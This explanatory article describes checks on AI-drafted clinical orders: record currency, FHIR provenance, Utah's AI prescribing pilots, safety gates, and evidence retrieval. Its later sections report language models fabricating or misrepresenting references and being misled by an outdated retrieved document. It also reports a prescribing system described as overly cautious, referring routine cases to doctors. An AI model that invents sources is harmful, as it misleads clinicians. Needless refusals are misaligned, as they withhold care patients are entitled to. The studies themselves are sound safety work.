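# Checks on AI-generated clinical recommendations before anyone acts on them

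## How an AI recommendation becomes a clinical action

In a fictional hospital, an AI system drafts a discharge prescription for oral morphine for a surgery patient. A newer blood test than the one the system used shows a kidney injury. Injured kidneys clear morphine's active breakdown products slowly, so an ordinary dose can make these products build up enough to suppress breathing. The doctor named to sign the prescription left the hospital's staff yesterday, and the vendor changed the AI model overnight.

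Clinical decision support (CDS) software has given clinicians patient-specific information and recommendations for decades. It ranges from simple drug-allergy alerts to AI models that propose a diagnosis or a dose. Most of it runs inside or alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a patient's clinical data and lets clinicians place orders. Newer systems also draft prescriptions, visit notes and referral letters. Some are AI agents, which can use software tools to change records or place orders as well as answer questions. The harm from a wrong recommendation comes when a person or program acts on it, so hospitals, vendors and regulators have been working out what to check just before that happens. The questions include whether the patient's record is up to date, whether the medical evidence is sound, which model wrote the recommendation, whether the person signing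 it is still authorized to do so, and whether a second person should look at the case first.

### From the record to the patient

The AI system bases the morphine prescription on data stored in the EHR. Laboratories, pharmacies, nurses and doctors add to the record at different times, and the system uses whatever was there when it fetched the data. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control layer around medical AI that can stop the action at this stage. It tests each input for completeness, format, plausible range and origin, and blocks the request if any test fails.

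Next the model produces a draft. The draft depends on the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its configuration (its instructions, settings, connected tools and the index of documents it searches). *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a sequence for producing advice based on published evidence. A search module finds relevant guidelines and trials in a curated library, a language model writes an answer from them and the patient's data, another module attaches the citations, and a logger records each step. The design has no prototype. A fixed rule outside the model, such as a maximum dose, can reject a draft before anyone sees it.

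The draft then appears on a clinician's screen, where the clinician can edit, reject or ignore it. The clinician has little chance of catching what the screen leaves out. If the morphine draft appears without the date of the kidney test behind it, the clinician would have to search for the newer test. Automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, also makes the clinician less likely to change or reject the draft. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) gives this bias as one reason for not leaving safety to human review alone.

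The draft becomes an order when the prescriber signs it. The prescriber can decline to sign, and the EHR can block a signature from an account that has lost its prescribing rights, provided someone has recorded the loss. The order then goes to a pharmacist, who can question it, call the prescriber or refuse to dispense. On a ward, a nurse gives the dose and can withhold it. No nurse gives the doses from a discharge prescription, so once the pharmacy has handed over the morphine, only the patient and whoever is at home can stop it from being taken.

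The action boundary is the point between a proposed action and its execution. A gate is a check, or set of checks, that the proposal must pass at that point. The morphine path has a boundary at signing and another at dispensing. A software gate is most useful just before the order leaves the EHR, because a proposal that fails there leaves nothing to undo. ClinGuard is a design for such a gate. Wu and colleagues have so far run it only on archived hospital data. It returns one of four verdicts on each proposal (approve, revise, veto or escalate to a person) and keeps high-risk orders as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

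Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew existing prescriptions through a chatbot run by the company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs the old label or pill bottle. Image recognition matches the name and identifies the drug and dose. If that fails, the patient gets a technical-support address and no renewal. The system then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a human provider licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot takes an eight-part history, including side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and the software compares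 the answers with clinical guidelines. Cases outside the guidelines go to a physician. For the other cases, the renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy marked as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

Many of these stopping points depend on what the patient reports. The history includes whether the patient says they have completed the right monitoring blood tests, which is weaker evidence than the results. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Jaiswal and colleagues point out that public materials do not show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

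### Advising, drafting and acting alone

Hospitals and companies place the human at different points between recommendation and action. In the simplest arrangement, the AI answers a question or raises an alert, and a clinician who agrees writes the order. This is already ordinary practice. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical licensing board list OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the literature, among the benefits already available. Alu and Oluwadare cite a survey in which one doctor in ten used ChatGPT or a similar model in day-to-day work, and the share has very probably grown since.

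In another arrangement, the AI drafts and a human signs. This is also common for paperwork. The Utah officials listed software that writes the visit note from the conversation in the room, along with drafting and coding tools. Firm numbers for AI-drafted orders are harder to find. The morphine prescription is one such order, and the stakes are higher than for a visit note because the prescriber may think about the dose only when signing.

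The AI acts alone when its output is carried out without a human first approving the individual case. Narrow automation has worked this way for years (some insulin pumps adjust the dose from a glucose sensor), but it is still rare for prescriptions. Wu and colleagues write that current AI tools for clinicians can document and advise but cannot act independently. Utah's pilots are a small exception. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers five: Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions, Nolla Health treats mild acne, and Expect Fitness provides physical therapy. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported the launch of the acne and physical-therapy pilots on October 5. None of the five could prescribe the morphine, because the state has excluded controlled substances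 from every prescribing pilot.

The prescribing pilots begin with a physician approving each case, and companies must meet set conditions before that review is reduced. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before they are sent and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software works by itself only after both stages. For Nolla, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply for lighter review once the AI and the physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed no "hard stop", a condition that requires referring the case to a human. Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, has hard stops for suicidality, signs of mania and pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

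Progress through these stages has been slow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation about three months after Doctronic's launch. Physicians were still reviewing every request in July, according to Perrone's (2026) Associated Press report, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Doctronic told the state that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September, according to Nonalgorithmic. Since a physician reviews the early renewals in each group before they go out, the number that reached a pharmacy without prior human review must be smaller, possibly much smaller. The head of Utah's AI office told Perrone that the system had so far been too cautious, often passing uncontroversial cases to doctors.

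Even a renewal that the software sends directly carries a physician's name and licence. That physician has approved a protocol but may never have seen the patient's case, so the human judgement comes earlier and covers every patient who fits the protocol. Xu and colleagues treat autonomy as a limited, revocable permission. Under Utah's rules for the acne and physical-therapy pilots, a severe adverse event similarly pauses the autonomous part and returns the pilot to full physician review.

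These arrangements can be hard to tell apart in practice. A doctor who signs a long queue of drafts without opening the charts has more or less let the AI act alone, whatever name the arrangement has in the hospital's policy.

### Provenance, currency and authority

Most of the checks on this path test for provenance, currency or authority. Provenance is the documented record of which data, evidence, software and people produced a recommendation. Currency means that the data, evidence and permission it relies on still hold at the moment of action. Authority is the legal and institutional permission of a particular person or system to order a particular action. In the morphine case, the kidney result is a problem of currency, and the signer's departure is a problem of authority. The overnight model change puts provenance in doubt because the version on file may not be the one that wrote the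 draft.

A recommendation can have any of these properties without the others, as some invented variants of the morphine draft show.

| Variant of the draft | Origin documented? | Still current? | Signer permitted? | Right for the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the hospital's pain guideline and yesterday's normal kidney test; today's test shows an injury | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fits today's results; the signer has no registration for controlled drugs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
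| Fits today's results and has a permitted signer; nobody recorded which model or sources produced it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good sources, today's results, permitted signer; the patient once reacted badly to morphine and nobody wrote it down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The properties depend on each other. Poor provenance makes currency hard to check, because nobody can tell whether a kidney result is current without knowing which result the model used and when the laboratory reported it. Authority can also become outdated, as it did for the doctor who left.

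Delay affects currency, meaning whether the information is still up to date, more than any other property. The time-of-check gap is the interval between verifying a fact and acting on it, during which the fact may change. Doctronic searches for newer prescriptions before taking the medical history, so the gap lasts at least as long as the chat. If the case then waits for a physician, the gap grows. Adding a human check can therefore make an earlier automated check less reliable. ClinGuard makes a similar trade-off by basing its verdict on a frozen, time-stamped snapshot of the patient's data. An auditor can reproduce the decision later, but the verdict doesn't account for a blood result that arrives after the freeze. Xu and colleagues suggest fixing in advance how long each output stays valid, after which the system would have to produce it again.

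The last row of the table is a concern because a recommendation can pass the checks on provenance, currency and authority and still be clinically wrong. The model may have weighed good evidence badly, or a crucial fact may be missing from the record. Doctronic's figures include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. In the pilot's design, a request reaches the AI's clinical assessment only after the identity and prescription checks, so these 13 had presumably passed them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their control layer cannot make an unvalidated model safe. They add that individually accurate outputs can combine into an unsafe course of treatment, for instance when two models assume different units or patient populations.

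### What makes an action consequential

Nobody can check everything to the same depth. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that physicians spend roughly fourteen hours a week on paperwork for refills and insurers' prior approvals. A delayed renewal can leave a patient without a blood-pressure drug. More consequential actions deserve more checking. How consequential an action is depends mostly on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how fast it would arrive, and whether a later step would catch the error.

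Utah's regulators are less willing to test a use at all when a wrong answer would be more harmful and harder to undo. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets Nolla's system prescribe acne creams but not isotretinoin, an acne capsule that can cause severe birth defects. It also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. Blood thinners were still on that list in July. Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, objected to their inclusion, telling Perrone that they become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. ClinGuard's settings also reflect this idea, since the system must be more confident to approve a medication change than an administrative draft.

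The faster a treatment harms a patient, the less time anyone has to notice and stop it. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient has days to stop using it, but an overdose can kill within hours.

Whether a later step would catch the error is the easiest of the four to misjudge, because a later step helps only if the person there has the relevant information and a reason to look. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) observed that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, which Doctronic's software cannot do. But the same pharmacist may not be able to see a hospital's kidney tests. Automation can also remove a check that earlier steps relied on. Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight* (2026) describes renewal as a clinical checkpoint, because kidney function or the patient's other medicines may have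 changed since the original prescription. Smith said much the same of his own practice, where he often finds that people's history or situation has changed when he sees them after six months. If a doctor wrote the first prescription expecting to see the patient at renewal, that visit may no longer take place.

On these criteria, the morphine prescription deserves about as much checking as a hospital can give a discharge order. An overdose can be fatal, and the antidote, naloxone, works quickly but someone has to be there to give it. The morphine would build up over repeated doses at home, where nobody is measuring the patient's breathing.

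## Checking that the patient's record is complete and current

To check whether the kidney result used to draft the morphine prescription is current, a gate needs the result's date, but a blood test has several. On a hypothetical morning in the same hospital, the AI system reads the record at 7:15 and drafts the prescription, and a doctor is due to sign it at 10:15.

| | Yesterday's normal result | Today's abnormal result |
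|---|---|---|
| True of the patient (nurse draws the blood) | 6:00 yesterday | 6:00 today |
| Recorded (laboratory posts the result) | 7:30 yesterday | 7:30 today |
| Last amended | 9:00 today, to fix a spelling mistake | Never |
| Read by the AI | 7:15 today | Never |

At 10:15, software that picks the most recently updated result would choose yesterday's normal one, because the spelling correction updated it last. Software that sorts by the time of the blood draw would find the injury. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a widely used format for exchanging health data from the standards body HL7, has separate fields for a test result's clinically relevant time and the time when that version of the result became available. Vreeman's *Observation Timing*, an entry on a US government site for health-data standards, defines the relevant time as the time of the procedure or specimen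 collection. It adds that very often nobody knows where a recorded date came from.

Free text makes it harder to tell how old information is. If a doctor copies Monday's note into Thursday's and edits two lines, "kidney function normal" now has Thursday's date. An imported medication list may show the import date on every line, even for a drug the patient stopped in spring. An AI summary written this morning may draw on last week's summary, which drew on a note from last year, and the original date can be lost at any step. Repetition also makes an old mistake look well supported, because all three documents contain it.

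A clinician's click to mark a problem list as reviewed is also weak evidence that the list is current. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 studies of these lists, which record a patient's diagnoses and other health issues. One study of 362,436 patients found that lists marked as reviewed were no shorter and had no fewer duplicates. The researchers suspected that many clinicians were just ticking the box. Researchers in another study, of about 550,000 patients, warned that software can infer a false course of disease from the order in which entries were made.

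### How health-data standards record origin and version

FHIR divides a record into small units called resources, such as one test result, one prescription or one allergy. A server that supports versioning gives each resource a version number and a last-updated time, and changes both when someone edits the resource. HL7 describes how software can use the version number to avoid overwriting other people's work. For example, software might read a prescription at version 23. When it sends a change back, it adds a line (the "If-Match" header) that names version 23. The server makes the change only if the prescription is still at that version. If a pharmacist has edited it in the meantime, the server returns the error "412 Precondition Failed", and the software has to read the prescription again.

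HL7 calls this a version-aware update. FHIR uses the term "conditional update" for a different operation, which finds its target by searching, for example by a laboratory's own reference number.

HL7 recommends full versioning but does not require it, because many working systems lack it and would be hard to rebuild. Servers that track versions can declare whether they also support version-aware updates. A gate can therefore read this declaration in advance, and a cautious hospital could refuse to let an AI agent write to a server that doesn't support these updates.

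A bigger limitation is that the version number protects only the resource that the software is changing. Signing the morphine draft updates the draft, so the server would detect a colleague's change to the dose but not the new kidney test, which the laboratory filed as a separate resource. Yesterday's result also still exists, and its version number would not show that a newer test has replaced it. To catch the injury, the gate has to repeat the search for kidney results just before signing and compare them with the results the model used.

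In 2018, a developer posting as dennispatterson described a gap in CDS Hooks, a standard for delivering suggestions from decision-support software inside the EHR, in *Issue #452 Managing resource contention*. A suggested change had no equivalent of the If-Match line, so if someone else edited the record before the clinician clicked "accept", accepting could wipe out that edit.

A version number also doesn't show who made a change or what they relied on. HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines a separate FHIR resource for this. It names the target (whatever the activity created or changed), the agents responsible, and the entities they used, each with a role such as "source", "quotation" or "revision". It has one field for when the activity occurred and another for when someone recorded it. For the morphine draft, the target would be the prescription, the agent would be the AI system acting on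 behalf of the hospital, and one source would be yesterday's kidney result. A gate can use the list of sources to determine which searches to repeat. The provenance record for a copied note could list the older note as a quotation, which would preserve the link to Monday's date.

HL7 requires only a target and an agent in a provenance entry. In release 5, the current published version, it made the recording time optional. It also doesn't require every system to support versioned references, and the draft of release 6 doesn't change this. A valid provenance entry can therefore contain none of the information a gate would need to check whether the record is current.

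HL7 is also writing a guide to labelling AI-generated data, *AI Transparency on FHIR*. The working build of version 1.0.0 is marked "not an authorized publication" and changes regularly. It requires any resource that AI has influenced to carry the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". HL7 made this label mandatory for whole resources when it revised an earlier ballot draft. A fuller provenance entry, listing the model, the prompt, the records the model received and any human reviewer, remains optional.

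The label would help with summaries of summaries, because a gate that finds it can stop counting the summary as independent support and go back to the original result. But the label is the same whether AI wrote one field or the whole document, and whether or not a clinician checked it. The system that produces the data also applies the label, and HL7's guide does not cover detecting unlabelled AI content.

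### How often the lists are wrong

Good timestamps are of limited use if the entries are wrong or missing, and in studies of medication lists, many are. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared three lists for each of 751 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who took several medicines. One list came from the general practitioner (GP), one from the pharmacist, and one from nurses who visited the patients at home and wrote down what they reported taking, without using the practice's list. The lists disagreed on about 22% of medicines, and for 72% of patients they disagreed on at least one.

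About a third of the disagreements were over dosage, and in almost another third only the patient mentioned the medicine. The lists disagreed especially often on painkillers, at 44%, and on 34% of psychiatric drugs and sedatives. Both groups matter for the morphine patient, because a second opioid or a sleeping pill would add to morphine's effect on breathing. The data date from 2010 to 2012, and shared records may have improved since. People who take many medicines have more chances of a mismatch, and we can't tell from a disagreement which list is wrong.

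An entry in a patient's record can be wrong because it is out of date or because it was never correct. *Evaluating the quality, feasibility and patient satisfaction of medication history taking*, a pilot study of patients with planned hospital admissions, counted the two kinds separately. In its baseline phase, researchers took thorough medication histories from six patients and found 33 discrepancies with the hospital's usual histories. In 22 cases nobody had updated the entry. The other 11 were errors such as a wrong dose or the removal of a medicine that the patient still took. Six patients are far too few to estimate a general rate, but a limit on the age of data would not catch errors like those 11.

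Medication lists are especially likely to contain errors when patients move between hospital and home. *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies*, a study of older hospital patients in Jordan, found at least one unintentional discrepancy in half of them, most often an omission. *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults*, a British analysis of GP records, reported better results. Hospitals had asked practices for 384 medication changes, and in 28 cases (about 7%) the practice neither made the change nor recorded a reason. Most of these were new long-term medicines that the practice never added.

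An allergy entry can be recent and accurate and still fail to trigger an alert if it was typed as free text, because the software matches coded drug names. A study in Nair and colleagues' review describes a US health system that had to clean up 242,330 free-text allergy entries, with hundreds of variants and misspellings of a single term. The review doesn't give the total number of allergy entries, so an error rate can't be calculated from this count.

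Nair and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 50% of clinically relevant chronic conditions were missing from problem lists. In records from 892,329 US primary-care patients, diagnoses stayed on the list far beyond the illness's expected duration. Another study found duplicate entries for 10% of patients.

Problem lists were much less complete at a London hospital. In *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested software that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes. They checked whether each diagnosis code assigned for billing had a matching entry on the problem list by discharge. 113 of 1,263 codes (9%) did before the software was introduced, and 170 of 3,336 (5%) did afterwards. Billing codes probably cover many minor or temporary conditions that nobody would put on a problem list, so the true gap is likely smaller. Some inpatient teams hardly used the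 lists. Clinicians told the researchers that they distrusted the lists and relied on their free-text notes, which leaves the lists even less complete. An AI system that reads only the structured list would miss most of what these doctors know.

Prompting clinicians to fix the problem list has had modest results. Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Diagnosis Alerts to Enhance Problem List Completeness*, counted 20,577 alerts about possible missing diagnoses at two US hospitals. Clinicians accepted just under 10% of them. That rate doesn't distinguish bad alerts from good ones that busy clinicians dismissed.

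How complete a record is also depends on the kind of information. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* compared a Florida health system's records for patients with type 2 diabetes with claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. The two sources agreed about 95% of the time on chronic kidney disease, 78% on stroke and 50% on heart attack. This is probably because a chronic condition comes up at visit after visit, while an ambulance may take someone with a heart attack to a different hospital.

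### Results that arrive after discharge

A record can also be accurate when the doctor signs it but incomplete because laboratory results are still pending. The review *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* reports a study by Roy and colleagues in which 41% of patients left hospital with at least one result pending. About 9% of these results required some action, and over 60% of the discharging physicians were unaware of them. The review also describes a study by El-Kareh and colleagues of 77,349 microbiology results, in which laboratories finalised 11% of the positive cultures after discharge, and 4.2% of those were clinically important and not yet addressed. That is a small share of all cultures, but missing one can be serious.

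*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child who had pain on urinating and was due to go home the next day. A doctor on the night shift ordered a urine culture, but the discharging team didn't know about it. The culture grew *E. coli*, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with an infection severe enough for intensive care, but recovered fully. At that hospital, staff took 8.4 days on average to mark a result as dealt with, and departmental averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days.

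Assigning someone to check for new test results seems to help. At a community hospital, a pharmacist reviewed newly finalised infection tests three times a week and contacted prescribers where needed. *Pharmacist-led Transitions of Care Intervention to Address Infectious Disease Tests* reports that the share of patients on appropriate treatment a week after discharge rose from 69% to 92%. The study compared 93 patients from before the reviews began with 98 from afterwards, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the rise.

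Pending tests are one of the few kinds of missing data that an automated check can detect. FHIR results have a status field with values such as "registered", "preliminary" and "final", so software can show the prescriber which tests have no final result. If a patient once reacted badly to morphine and nobody recorded it, no status field shows that the information is missing.

### How quickly a fact goes out of date

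A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a gate can trust something it has read. Suppose an item changes at random moments at an average rate λ, and its age is t. The probability that it hasn't changed in that time is exp(−λt), so the probability that it has changed at least once is

1 − exp(−λt).

Suppose new kidney results reach the record once every 12 hours on average, so λ is 1/12 per hour. The AI read the record at 7:15, three hours before the signature, so λt is 3/12, or 0.25. The chance that a new result has arrived since then is 1 − exp(−0.25), about 22%. When a recommendation depends on several items, their rates add. With five independent items that each change this often, the chance that at least one has changed is about 71%.

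This 22% concerns the record, and the gate can remove nearly all of it by reading the record again. The patient's condition may also have changed since the last test. Yesterday's blood sample was about 28 hours old at signing. Even if the patient's kidney function changed meaningfully only once every two days on average, the chance that it had changed since the sample would be about 44%. Reading the record again would reveal such a change only if someone had done another test.

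One age limit can't suit every kind of data because λ, the rate at which an item changes, varies so much. If a hospital accepts a probability p that an item has changed since it was recorded, the item's maximum age is −ln(1 − p)/λ. For p = 5%, that is about a twentieth of the average time between changes. The rates in this table are invented.

| Item | Average time between changes | Age at which the chance of change reaches 5% |
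|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure of an unstable patient | 10 minutes | About 30 seconds |
| Kidney function after surgery | 2 days | About 2.5 hours |
| Medication list of a patient at home | 60 days | About 3 days |
| List of chronic diagnoses | 2 years | About 5 weeks |

A single 24-hour limit would be far too loose for blood pressure and would reject diagnosis lists that are still good. A hospital that tests kidney function once a day can't meet the 2.5-hour limit in the kidney row, so it would have to accept a larger chance that kidney function has changed or order another test. It could reasonably accept that chance for a skin cream and retest before giving a risky drug such as morphine.

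The formula assumes that changes come at a steady average rate, but in medicine they tend to cluster. A medication list may stay the same for a year and then change five times during one admission. A patient whose blood pressure has just collapsed has a much higher λ for kidney injury than the average patient on the ward. So after an event such as surgery, a transfer or a new drug, a gate should probably treat data from before the event as out of date, however recent it is. Some test results also lag behind changes in the patient's condition. Creatinine, the waste product measured in the usual kidney test, can take a day or more to rise after an injury, so even a fresh sample may look normal. A blood group almost never changes, so the age of the record hardly matters, but someone may have recorded the wrong group.

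### A device gateway that rejects outdated proposals

Bedside devices change state much faster than a chart does. In *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, Gerlach and Fischer (2026) built a prototype that sits between AI agents and devices such as patient monitors and ventilators. An agent can use it to read measurements and alarms and to propose changes, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45%, but the prototype never sends a command to a device, even after approval.

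For each proposal, the gateway stores the version number of the device state it was based on, a digital fingerprint of the data, the version of the safety policy and an expiry time. Before it records an approval, the gateway repeats the policy check and compares the proposal with the device's current state. In one test, it rejected an agent's proposal that relied on version 1 of the state because version 2 existed by the time of the check. It also rejected a proposal whose data were older than a five-second limit, and another that relied on a reading marked invalid. The approver cannot override these refusals.

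Gerlach and Fischer ran 14 scripted sequences of events, including delayed, duplicated and out-of-order updates, and older data never replaced newer data. In seven policy tests, the gateway accepted three valid proposals as dry runs and rejected four faulty ones. Seven approval tests ended with two approvals, one denial, three expiries and one proposal still pending. Every case matched the result the researchers had specified. They also gave five language models tasks that included spotting outdated readings, and with fully labelled data, none of the models misjudged whether a reading was current. The main attraction of the design, however, is that the gateway's refusals don't depend on the model noticing outdated readings.

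Gerlach and Fischer ran a finite set of software tests with simulated devices and no hospital network. They fed the gateway prepared sequences instead of a continuous stream, and no clinicians tried it. They also point out that a reading can have a recent timestamp even if the sensor is faulty, the clocks disagree or the device is connected to the wrong patient.

Hospital staff add to a chart all day, so a gate that rejected every draft after any change to the patient's record would block the morphine prescription even if someone had only recorded the patient's lunch. The gate would have to check only for changes to the facts that matter for each draft. For the morphine prescription, these are the kidney results, the other sedating drugs, the allergies and perhaps the patient's breathing rate. Someone has to list these facts for each kind of order, and the gate would miss changes to any fact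 left off the list.

### Data from patients' own AI tools

Patients also bring in conclusions from AI tools that the hospital doesn't control. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) discusses consumer chatbots that combine what users type with data from wearable devices and, if the user connects them, personal health records. One of its examples is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026.

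In one example, a patient with high blood pressure arrives with a chatbot's summary, which concludes that control has worsened and recommends stronger treatment. The clinician needs to know what data the summary is based on. The readings might come from a validated home cuff, which measures blood pressure, or from a watch, which may estimate it from other signals. The patient might have typed them in from memory, or the chatbot might have inferred a trend from incomplete data. The dates of the readings matter just as much, because if a doctor raised the dose ten days ago, a 30-day average mostly reflects the old treatment.

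Xie and colleagues want developers to disclose the model and its version, the data sources, the dates and time windows, and which values the tool measured and which it inferred. Recent, consistently high readings that fit the clinical record could then inform the discussion. If the source is unclear, they advise treating the summary as patient-reported and confirming it by ordinary clinical assessment. Their suggested intake form asks for a screenshot, the name of the tool, the date and time, the period the data cover and the patient's reason for raising the advice. Nobody has validated the form. Xie and colleagues expect many consumer tools to keep disclosing little in the near term.

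Accurate, correctly dated data can still omit a decisive fact. In another of their examples, a chatbot suggests more insulin based on a diabetic patient's glucose-sensor data. The patient's specialist advises against it because the patient has recently had episodes of low blood sugar that the data did not capture.

The risk grows when someone copies a reading reported by the patient into the chart. If a nurse enters a blood pressure of 150/95 without its source or date, the next AI system to process the record can't distinguish a watch's estimate from a clinic measurement, and may treat a month-old reading as today's. FHIR has fields that would prevent this, since a provenance entry can name the patient or a device as the agent, and the result has a field for the clinically relevant time. But the nurse has to ask where the reading came from and when it was taken, and then fill in those fields.

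## Checking the medical evidence behind the recommendation

Even if the patient's record is complete and current, the dose in the morphine draft could be wrong because of the medical source behind it. If the draft cites a pain guideline, a reviewer needs to know that the guideline exists, supports the dose, applies to this patient, and has not been replaced, corrected or retracted. Each of these needs its own check, because a real guideline can support the dose in the draft and still be two years out of date.

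### How outdated medicine gets into an answer

A language model learns medicine from training data that ends at a cutoff date. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that medical societies had changed. In each question, one option matched the current guideline and another an older version. GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. The models they tested did gradually worse on more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model knows everything published before its cutoff date.

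The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using passages retrieved from a library of documents. Software first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, a search program adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The hospital can update the library without retraining the model.

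RAG can help a lot when the library is current. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization released its 2024 hepatitis B guideline. The researchers wrote five cases in which the old and new guidelines led to different treatments. GPT-4's agreement with the new guideline was 51% without the text and 91% with it. Five cases are few and GPT-4 is an old model, but no model could have been trained on a guideline released only days earlier.

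RAG can make a good model worse if the library is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts and recommendations that had changed, 87 of them medical. They asked models about each one without any documents, then added one outdated document and counted how many correct answers became wrong. With the outdated document, 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers became wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, the share was 37% when the document came without further instructions and 75% when the researchers told the model to follow it. An instruction to follow the hospital's library, which many designers would see as a safety feature, could therefore make an outdated library more dangerous.

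Telling the models the date of the question made little difference. Ahmed and colleagues gave two large models the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the advice changed and once with it dated after. One model switched to the new answer on only 6 of 50 topics, and the other on 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, both switched on at least 47. A library should therefore store an end date for each recommendation as well as a publication date. Ranking search results partly by date also reduced errors by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the dates were wrong, however, the software never ranked the current document first.

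A search can also retrieve the old and new guidelines together, since they cover the same topic in similar words. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in roughly this situation. The models received the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions, 152 of which changed a dose or schedule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. An incomplete answer can still be safe, and 91.6% of the model's answers were clinically correct.

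Another AI model graded those answers. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new text reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but hardly changed how many were complete.

Live search doesn't reliably improve a model's accuracy on current guidance. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two sets of research tools. One raised its accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the system found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents from the web, and the model answered wrongly.

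### Checking that the source exists and supports the claim

Models still invent references, especially when they answer from memory. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) reports a March 2026 test that asked three models, with web search switched off, for 300 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and illnesses. Of these references, 28.3% did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. A RAG system should do better, because it can copy references from its library.

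A correct answer can come with unreliable references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 reached expert-level accuracy on an orthopaedic exam but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references. These faulty references appeared with correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Software can look up each reference in PubMed, an index of medical papers, or Crossref, which holds publishers' records. It needs to test the link and also compare the title, authors and year with the record. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, three of the 85 references that the models invented had a working identifier, so checking only the link would have missed them.

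A real paper may also cite sources that nobody can find. The notice *Retraction* (2026) covers a systematic review by Khalpey, King and Abraham of small language models in healthcare. After a reader raised concerns, the journal found that 25 of the 35 studies in the review matched no identifiable source. Before its retraction in September 2026, the review would have passed a check that only confirmed it existed.

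The next step is to compare the claim with the source. One strict method requires the model to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim, so that software can search for the quote in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models and 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A separate AI model judged whether the quotes supported every part of each claim.

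| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quotes fully support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5's low score is mostly due to quotes that were too short. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. But a short quote can still leave part of a prescription unsupported. If the morphine draft recommends 10 mg every four hours and quotes only "oral morphine is suitable after surgery", the quote supports the drug but not the dose or the interval.

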